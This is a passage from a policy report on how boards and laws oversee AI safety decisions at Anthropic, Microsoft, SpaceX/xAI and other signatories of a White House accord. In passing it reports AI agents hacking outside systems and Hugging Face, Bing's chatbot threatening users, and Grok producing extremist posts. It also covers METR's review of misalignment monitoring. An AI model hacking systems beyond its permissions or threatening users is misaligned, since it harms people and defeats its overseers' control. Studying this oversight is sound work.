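That approval can allow major changes to the policy. Anthropic originally promised to pause training or delay deployment if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3.0, the largest revision so far, was published on February 24, 2026, and dropped the promise in that form. It separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from stronger measures it thought the whole industry should adopt. According to *TIME*, Anthropic would now delay development only if it considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

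Kaplan told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world might become less safe if Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued. Critics could reply that a promise to pause matters most when competition makes it hard to keep. Both arguments depend on what rivals would do, which is difficult to predict, and an independent board could reasonably accept either.

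Version 3.0 also added requirements that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months, publish a plan for improving its safeguards, and in some cases let outsiders review the risk report. These reports should give directors a fuller view of the company's risks than separate reports on each model would.

The trust had limited influence over the revision. Its directors held three of the six occupied seats, one of them for less than two weeks. The trustees could only advise, and Anthropic does not appear to have published their advice. The trust could have threatened to replace its directors in order to keep the old promise, but there is no sign that it did.

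Anthropic made an earlier, smaller revision in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model, so that the standard no longer required protecting the model's weights from some sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons, since few companies can stop a skilled employee who already has access to sensitive systems. But directors who approve a change so close to a release need to know whether the model would have met the old standard.

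In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment more on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models than on what it had observed in current ones. The judgment therefore depended heavily on forecasts by the people building the models, and directors would find those forecasts hard to check on their own.

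### How much directors can trust the risk reports

METR examined one part of Anthropic's risk reporting in a review published on October 20, 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

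That distinction matters to a board because a director who read only "low risk" would not know why the risk was low. If a model is safe because it is not yet capable enough to do great harm, the next model may not be safe, even if the company changes nothing else.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some of its concern came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Directors can ask for the withheld material, so they may have known more than the public, but they would still have been relying on methods that METR doubted. In November METR added that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI research was speeding up.

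Anthropic deserves some credit for these findings, since it gave METR the access that made them possible. The trust could also ask outside reviewers to brief its directors without executives present, as the assessor in Meta's privacy settlement does. The rules described here don't guarantee such a meeting.

### Whether the trust would oppose management

The trust appears never to have publicly opposed Anthropic's management, whether by objecting to a release or a change in the safety policy, or by removing a director over a disagreement. The trustees may have changed decisions in private, and managers may have avoided proposals they expected the trust to resist. Neither would be visible to the public, and the trust does not publish its advice.

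Frazier called Anthropic's structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen, but also "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Turnover since 2023 has weakened the concern about independence, though earlier trustees chose each new one.

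Mowshowitz doubted the trust's focus more than its honesty, calling it a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The appointments fit that description. Its current directors have run large companies, and none of the four trustees in October had made a career of AI safety research. Experienced executives may be better than researchers at standing up to a chief executive, but they would need expert help to recognize when a technical report should worry them.

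Anthropic defends the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, a claim it made when it announced Bernanke's appointment. The structure supports this claim in one important respect, because a director who votes against a launch can keep the seat without the chief executive's support. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 will give its directors an early chance to use that protection.

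## Safety review at Microsoft and xAI

Microsoft has no controlling founder, while Elon Musk has more control over SpaceX, which owns his AI company xAI, than Mark Zuckerberg has over Meta. Yet Microsoft's directors do not appear to make release decisions either, which suggests that founder control is not the main reason directors stay out of them. Microsoft has more layers of safety review than xAI, but its executives run them, and the company once let the public use an early version of GPT-4 before the responsible reviewers had cleared it.

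### Microsoft's internal reviewers

Bill Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020, and no shareholder now holds close to a majority of the votes. Satya Nadella is both chief executive and chairman, but most of the directors are independent and could dismiss him.

Microsoft's oldest AI review body is the Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee, which dates from 2017 and advises senior executives. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who helped lead it, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of the committee's advice, which executives were free to ignore.

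The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft set up in 2019, has more formal authority. It decides which uses of AI the company restricts, according to Microsoft's report to the OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Staff must also notify the office of "sensitive uses", those that could affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights, and then complete extra review steps.

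Reviewing uses works well for software with a known purpose but less well for a general-purpose model, because customers will find uses Microsoft never considered. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) therefore covers the company's most capable models separately. Staff look for early signs of high-risk capabilities and add safeguards in proportion to the risk. In the version that METR compared, executives made the final decision.

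On Microsoft's board, the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee has handled responsible AI. It reviews the company's policies and advises the board and management, but it does not appear to vote on releases. A committee member who objected to a model would have to persuade the full board to step in.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, a review group from the two companies and not a board of directors. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the group's procedures dated from 2021. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through this process.

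Microsoft tested an early, unreleased version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the joint board's clearance, according to a *New Yorker* investigation summarized by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

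Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, at first told *The New York Times* that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. The company later confirmed that they had. OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, according to Windows Central. Microsoft's confirmation does not establish who at OpenAI knew about the tests. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leaders did not know at the time, but somebody there must have known of the plan in order to advise against it.

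Microsoft's 2023 statement could still be accurate if the joint board reviewed GPT-4 before its full launch, but by then members of the public had used a version of it. Meta's plan could also allow limited trials before review.

The joint board also had little means to enforce its decisions, because Microsoft ran Bing and could put a model into it without the reviewers' help. No controlling founder overruled the board, so the episode shows that ordinary managers can also bypass a safety check.

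### The ethics team that Microsoft cut

In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganization in October 2022 left it with roughly seven.

Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting about that reorganization. In it, John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told the team that Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were putting heavy pressure on staff to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI.

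Both accounts may be right. Specialists inside product teams can catch problems early, and Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI. But the cuts removed a group that could question a product without being responsible for shipping it, just as the company was adding OpenAI's models to its main products. There is no public sign that Microsoft's directors voted on the decision.

### The draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct

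On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft code for the behavior of its own models. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Under the code, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and it must communicate in ways people can understand. A model that breaks the code to complete a task has failed the task. Models also may not help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out offensive cyber operations, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026).

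Microsoft gave the public six weeks to comment on its draft AI code of conduct and planned to publish a revised version near the end of the year. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the company would then use the code to train its models, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). He called the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "a warning shot".

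Enforcement would therefore begin with Suleyman's division, which builds the models and would train them to follow the code. Microsoft does not appear to have assigned its directors, or anyone outside the company, to check the results. That is a weakness because a model that follows the code in tests could still break it elsewhere. Microsoft could ask the Office of Responsible AI to test each model against the code and report failures to a board committee.

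Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code also applies only to Microsoft's own models, not to other developers' models that the company hosts for its customers. The hosted models have included xAI's Grok.

### Musk's control of SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Musk now calls the business SpaceXAI and plans to rename it SpaceXSI, after "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the sale, sets out the terms of Musk's control.

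SpaceX is a Texas corporation with one-vote Class A shares and ten-vote Class B shares. Musk holds 91.6% of the Class B shares and about 82.3% of all votes. Class B holders alone elect just over half the directors, and both classes together elect the rest, so Musk can fill every seat.

Musk's Class B shares carry about 81% of the total vote, and the whole class carries about 88.5%. Class A shares carry the remaining 11.5%, and Musk owns some of those too. If every other Class A shareholder voted against him, they would cast only about 10% of the votes.

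Protections that could restrain Zuckerberg would not restrain Musk, because his voting majority is too large. His votes alone could meet the two-thirds requirement that protects Meta's privacy committee, and even a four-fifths requirement.

Only a majority of the Class B shares can remove Musk from the board or from his leadership posts. Investors wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that "as a mathematical matter" he can be fired only if he votes against himself. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called the provision "not common" because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

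Meta's directors could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive before he replaced them. SpaceX's directors could vote against releasing a Grok model, but they could not dismiss Musk for releasing it anyway.

The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that the Class B shares keep their extra votes indefinitely unless a holder transfers them. It wants companies to give up such shares within seven years of going public unless each class of shareholders votes to keep them.

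### Who sits on SpaceX's board

When SpaceX went public, its board considered five of its eight directors independent. Roelof Botha, a venture capitalist and long-time ally of Musk, joined as an independent director on June 16 (Gibson, *Roelof Botha joins SpaceX board*, 2026). The board returned to eight directors in September when Donald Harrison, a Google executive, resigned, reportedly without any disagreement with the company (Free Press Journal, *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years*, 2026).

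| Director | Independent, according to SpaceX | Connection to Musk or his companies |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | No | Founder, chairman and chief executive |
| Gwynne Shotwell | No | President of SpaceX |
| Antonio Gracias | No | Tesla director, 2007–2021; joined the boards of Neuralink and The Boring Company in May 2026 |
| Roelof Botha | Yes | Former chief financial officer of PayPal, which Musk once led |
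| Ira Ehrenpreis | Yes | Current Tesla director |
| Randy Glein | Yes | Observer at SpaceX's board from 2009 until he became a director in 2026 |
| Steve Jurvetson | Yes | Tesla director, 2009–2020 |
| Luke Nosek | Yes | Co-founder of PayPal; SpaceX director since 2008 |

Long business relationships do not by themselves make a director dependent under Nasdaq's rules. They can help, since Musk may listen to people he has known for 20 years. But directors who have profited from backing him may be slow to oppose him. The filing's biographies of the outside directors mention no work on AI safety, although Nosek sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought it.

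SpaceX planned two board committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations. Neither has AI safety among its listed duties. The audit committee helps oversee legal compliance, so a breach of an AI law might be brought to it. The full board oversees the company's most significant risks, while managers assess those risks and put controls in place.

The directors can create other committees and have done so for a possible merger with Tesla, Musk's car company. In November 2026, Botha and Glein took charge of SpaceX's side of the talks, according to TMTPost's *SpaceX和特斯拉委派五名董事负责合并谈判*, a Chinese news item. Because Musk leads both companies, a merger creates an obvious conflict of interest and a risk of lawsuits, so SpaceX has a strong reason to involve independent directors. It faces less legal pressure to involve them in a Grok release.

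SpaceX has also made it harder for shareholders to sue. Wang, a Reuters reporter, found provisions in the filing that could limit some claims, force disputes into arbitration and restrict where investors can sue. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk will be king at SpaceX* reports that most cases would go to arbitration or to the Texas Business Court, which opened in 2024. Ann Lipton, a law professor, told TechCrunch that in most cases, "There isn't going to be a lawsuit." Texas gives companies more room than Delaware to restrict lawsuits, which is partly why SpaceX's shareholders have less of the leverage that stopped Meta's first plan for non-voting shares.

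### xAI's public benefit status and risk framework

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a status similar to Anthropic's. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its performance every year and to publish a report on it. These reports could have given outsiders regular information but would not have given them a say over releases.

xAI ended this status in May 2024 without announcing it, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites state records and a CNBC report. At the time, Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its founding mission. Unlike OpenAI, xAI had never been a charity, so attorneys general had no comparable leverage over it.

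xAI was also slow to finish its frontier safety framework. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published a draft in February 2025, promising a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May 2025 that xAI had missed this deadline. xAI published the final version on August 20, six weeks after releasing Grok 4, its most capable model at the time.

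One unusually precise xAI criterion requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. In its November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1, xAI reported a rate of 49% for the version that reasons before it answers. A director could easily check such a number, but would learn only that the model had met a very lenient standard. The power to approve xAI's criteria would therefore matter more than the power to check compliance with them.

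Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has obliged xAI to follow its framework, but the company can still decide how strict to make it.

### Grok's Hitler posts and Microsoft's response

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X, the social network that xAI owned. Company staff deleted posts and temporarily stopped the chatbot from replying in text. xAI apologized four days later. It blamed a software update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok imitate extremist posts by X's users. Musk gave his own explanation on X, saying Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate.

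Two months earlier, after Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, xAI had blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and promised that employees would no longer be able to make such changes without review. The July update either passed that review or was made in a way the review did not cover. A board committee could have asked which and delayed Grok 4 until it had an answer. Musk introduced the new model within days, and no xAI director appears to have commented publicly.

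Microsoft was then preparing to offer Grok 4 to customers of Azure, its cloud service. According to TechStory, it spent July red-teaming the model, with specialists attacking it to find unsafe behavior. The findings were reportedly "ugly", and Microsoft limited the model to a private preview for selected customers, as Çıtak (2025) reported in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*. xAI had already released the model to the public.

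This is good evidence that Microsoft's review can affect a launch. But the company had less to lose by delaying a supplier's model than one of its own. Earlier that year Nadella had personally sped up the testing of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so that Azure could offer it quickly. The chief executive's priorities seem to have affected how cautious Microsoft was, even though he does not control the shareholder vote.

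A former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, later accused the company of ignoring warnings. Kim left in September 2025 and sued xAI and SpaceX in California the following June, days before the share sale, according to iFeng's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The complaint alleges that xAI fired Kim for raising safety concerns, including that Grok might encourage discrimination or spread information about weapons of mass destruction. The companies had not responded when the report appeared. SpaceX's filing names no board committee where an engineer could raise a concern about a model's safety.

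### The sexualized images of early 2026

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok on X to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear nearly undressed. X first limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. On January 14 it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California had opened investigations.

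Musk was the most visible person in the response. He said that users who made illegal images would face consequences and that he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok. CNN reported that he had complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image tool before the scandal. If so, a safety employee who wanted tighter limits would have had to oppose the company's owner.

The restrictions followed public anger and government action, and no public evidence suggests that directors asked for them. SpaceX acquired xAI less than three weeks after the January 14 announcement, so SpaceX's directors knew, or should have known, about both Grok scandals when the company set up its board committees that June.

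SpaceX testified about AI safety before the New York City Council in October 2026, after missing an earlier meeting and receiving a subpoena, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026).

### How much founder control explains

Microsoft's record makes it hard to blame founders for directors' absence from release decisions. In February 2023, after its Bing chatbot threatened users and told a reporter it loved him, executives within days limited the length of conversations. Directors had no more visible a role in that decision than in xAI's response to Grok. Most boards leave product decisions to managers, and Microsoft treated AI models as products.

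Founder control matters more when directors want to intervene. Microsoft's directors could replace Nadella if he released a model against their instructions, but SpaceX's directors could not remove Musk. Microsoft's board is not known to have threatened to replace a CEO over AI safety, but executives may avoid a confrontation with the board if they know it has that power.

The two companies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of a founder. Microsoft is more than 25 years older than SpaceX and sells to banks, hospitals and governments, which may refuse to buy a chatbot that praises Hitler. That alone could explain Microsoft's caution over Grok 4. Musk's own views also matter, since Zuckerberg controls Meta too but has promised its board a role in AI safety.

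A better test would follow one company through a change in control. Comparing Anthropic's release decisions before and after its founders gained their voting majority may eventually provide one. But the company went public at the same time, so any change in its behavior could come from the new investors instead.

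## The White House Accord and laws that address boards

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, five of the companies described so far and the chipmaker Nvidia promised to have a committee of independent directors oversee AI safety. The accord is voluntary, and Zuckerberg helped write it. The European Union, California and New York have adopted rules on how AI developers manage risk. Those rules carry fines but require little of directors.

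### The four layers

"Super intelligence" in the accord's title means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. The text is only a page long. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls:

1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
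2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** oversees the teams that run the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

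Listed companies already check their accounts in much the same way. Staff keep the books, internal auditors test the procedures, an accounting firm examines the results, and the board's audit committee hears from all of them. Directors therefore have several sources of information, so one executive would find it harder to hide a problem.

Under the accord's fourth layer, the committee must "ensure" that the company fixes problems, not just receive reports. But the accord gives the committee no particular power to do that. If executives called a flaw minor and wanted to launch anyway, the committee could insist on a fix only if the company's board had given it the authority.

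### Who signed

Trump signed the accord with representatives of six companies: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Press accounts can suggest a different number. Rugaber and colleagues' own story begins with "a large group" of leaders. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), named five executives at the meeting but not Musk. Some reports list xAI, while others list its parent company, SpaceX.

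Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Both companies build their own models and sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services. The accord therefore does not cover a model that Microsoft builds and releases.

### Zuckerberg's part in writing it

The idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported this the day after the signing. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to others before the lunch, while Huang gathered support among the guests.

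Politico's sources described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect, though two of them said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. The account comes from unnamed people, but two news organizations each confirmed it with several sources.

In August, Zuckerberg had encouraged other labs to adopt something like Meta's plan for its board and suggested an industry-wide version. The accord partly delivers that. It also fits his view that each lab should set its own pace, because it doesn't require any company to slow down or give anyone outside the company a say over releases. Zuckerberg called it "a start" and said the companies might do more.

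### A voluntary promise

The accord sets no penalties, and the original text had no deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. A company that falsely said it had passed an independent audit could face claims that it misled customers or investors. But no regulator can fine a company merely for failing to set up the committee.

The main outside pressure comes from the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It can call the companies to meetings and publicize their promises, which is how the accord got its first deadlines. It is uncertain how hard the task force will push. On the day of the signing, Trump also promised never to stifle the growth of AI.

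### The deadlines set in December

On December 3, 2026, the task force met with the six companies, and the White House published dates for the first steps. This table follows the summary in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Date | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
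| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The last date is less firm than the others. The companies "committed" to having minimum standards by the end of January but "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

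The order of the steps also weakens the committee. The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the target date for the committee's meeting, so managers may well choose the firm that checks their work. For financial audits, US law requires a listed company's audit committee to appoint, pay and oversee the accounting firm itself, and every member of that committee must be independent, even at a controlled company. Meta's privacy settlement similarly requires the privacy committee to approve the assessor.

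The auditors also have no deadline. A committee that meets in January will probably have a plan, a new set of standards and the name of an auditor, but no audit. It could still ask at that meeting for results before the next major release.

The White House said the purpose of that meeting was to review the company's compliance with the accord. A company could comply by forming a team, hiring an auditor and writing standards, even if the standards were weak. The directors would need to ask the harder question of whether the controls would catch a dangerous model.

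### Which companies are ready

None of the six companies appears to have publicly named an auditor under the accord or announced a new board committee for it by early December. Some already have bodies that could fill the role:

- **OpenAI** has the Safety and Security Committee, which can already halt a release. METR and three other outside groups began assessing its models from inside the company in November, and they might count as external evaluators.
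- **Google's** parent, Alphabet, has a Risk and Compliance Committee made up of three independent directors. Its charter does not mention AI, so the board would need to widen it or give the work to another committee.
- **Meta** could use its audit and privacy committee, which already oversees product compliance in generative AI.
- **SpaceX** could add AI safety to the duties of its audit committee.
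- **Anthropic** could fill a committee with directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected. Amodei could not remove them, so they would be better placed than the directors of Meta or SpaceX to report bad news.

The accord does not appear to define "independent". If companies use their stock exchange's definition, Musk's long-time business partners could sit on SpaceX's committee, and Zuckerberg's votes would elect every member of Meta's. Both companies could then comply with the accord without changing who controls their committees.

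### How the accord compares with Meta's August plan

The accord would improve in three ways on Meta's August plan to have its board approve safety criteria. It calls for a committee of independent directors, which would exclude Zuckerberg, while Meta's plan refers to the whole board, which he chairs. It covers training as well as deployment, so the committee should hear about a dangerous model even if Meta never releases it. It also gives the directors a source of evidence outside management.

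But under the August plan, Meta's directors would approve the criteria that a model must meet, a power that the accord lacks. Under the accord, managers could write lenient controls, the auditor could confirm that those controls worked as written, and the committee could receive a clean report.

The accord doesn't mention individual releases. A committee could satisfy it by reading reports at quarterly meetings, even if the company launched two models between meetings. Meta's August plan does commit the company to a review of each release, though perhaps not before the launch.

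The two promises would work better together. Meta's board could tell one committee to approve the criteria, receive the auditor's reports and examine each model before launch. Meta does not appear to have explained how it will combine the promises, though the January deadline would be an obvious time to do so.

### Rules that carry penalties

Laws in three places already regulate how AI developers manage serious risks. They differ most in what a regulator can do to a company that ignores them.

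| Rule | Duty that concerns directors or management | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Assign oversight of serious risks to a board committee or another independent body | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act | Voluntary; the Act behind it is in force, and fines have been possible since August 2026 |
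| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance; send staff safety reports to officers and directors every quarter | $1 million per violation of the rules on frameworks, published reports and incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |

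Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so the largest European fine would be about $6 billion. Meta earns $1 million, the amount of the California fine, in less than three minutes. The California fine therefore matters mainly for the publicity and the lawsuit that would come with it.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose "systemic risk", meaning serious harm on a large scale. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. For these models, the Act itself does not specify what a company's directors must do.

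The detail is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company can sign the code as a way to show that it obeys the Act. Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory must divide responsibility for systemic risk among its board, its executives and its staff. The chapter describes one arrangement that will normally be enough:

- A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
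- Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates.
- At least one other senior executive, who does not run research or products, supports and monitors that work.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the overseeing body assurance that the process is adequate.

The third of these would require a change at Meta. Under its current framework, the Director of Alignment and Risk works for the Chief AI Officer, who is also responsible for building the models. A risk officer outside that chain of command could take a worrying result to the directors without first persuading the executive who wants to launch.

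Signatories to the code also agree not to go ahead with a model unless they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. Each signatory decides who makes that judgment, so executives can keep that power. Like the accord, the code gives directors oversight but not the decision to release a model.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first signatories the Commission listed in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. It did not object specifically to a board committee, and a little over a year later Zuckerberg drafted an accord that calls for one. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way.

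Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these parts of the Act. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Zuckerberg could not use his votes to overturn such an order. Of the rules and promises described in this section, only the AI Act lets someone outside the company stop a release, and that power covers only Europe.

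### California's SB 53

California's law places its strictest requirements on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a frontier safety framework that explains how their internal governance ensures that staff carry it out. The law does not require directors to approve the framework. Executives can change it at any time, as long as the company publishes any significant change and its reasons within 30 days.

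The law's most useful provision for directors is in its whistleblower protections. Large developers must let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously. They must share those reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, that person does not receive it.

This fills a gap at Meta, where such reports do not go to the board under the company's own framework. A safety engineer's anonymous warning about a dangerous model should now reach all twelve directors. Zuckerberg would see it too, unless it accused him. But three months is a long time to wait when a launch may be days away, and the directors have no duty to respond.

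Only California's attorney general can seek the $1 million fine. The fine covers failures to publish required documents, report incidents or follow the framework, along with false statements about catastrophic risk. The quarterly report to directors is instead required by the state's labor code, which employees can enforce in court.

In an early dispute over a company's own framework, The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53. It said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Directors who approve a framework could settle questions like this before a release.

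### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the text close to California's.

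From January 1, 2027, large developers must publish a framework that describes their internal governance and must report safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and the attorney general can sue. The act has no equivalent of California's quarterly report to directors. A board could comply with the act's governance rules without doing more than it does now, as long as the company described its governance accurately.

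### The dispute over self-policing

Supporters of the accord think companies can respond to new risks faster than legislators can. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord aimed to balance room for innovation with regulation, and that innovation also makes models safer. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei was more cautious, telling reporters that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion".

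Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much. Jia pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expected the consequences to grow as models improve. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken less than two weeks before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Anthropic's experience supports his point about the race. Its board approved a policy that dropped the company's promise to pause, and an executive defended the change by pointing to competitors. A board committee does not remove the competition that directors and managers both face. If all six companies adopted equally strict controls, none would lose much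 by following them, but the accord lets each company write its own.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a giant loophole in the accord and asked who would audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance services and would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the problem is real. A federal oversight board inspects the accounting firms that audit listed companies, while no comparable body checks whether an AI auditor is competent or too close to its client.

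The laws also fall short of what Pascal wants. New York weakened its act before it took effect, and California's fines are very small for companies of this size. For now, American directors who want to hold back a model will get more help from their own company's rules than from state law.

According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI already had a board committee on safety with the power to halt releases, but it isn't clear whether the warnings reached it. The accord's requirement that internal teams report to directors addresses the right problem if the committee never received the warnings, but would not have been enough if it did.

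## Legal ways to make a board's safety authority bind a founder

Delaware courts expect directors to monitor their company's most serious risks, and shareholders who accused directors of failing to do so have won settlements worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But shareholders usually sue after the harm, which does little to help a board stop a founder who wants to release a model next week. To give the board that power, a company has to put the board's authority in a document that the founder cannot change alone.

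### The duty of oversight

The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a health care company accused of illegally paying doctors for referrals. Directors breach this duty if they make no real attempt to set up a system that reports central risks to them, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it. Richards, Layton & Finger's *What Is Oversight?* (2019) notes that Delaware courts have long considered such claims among the hardest to win in corporate law.

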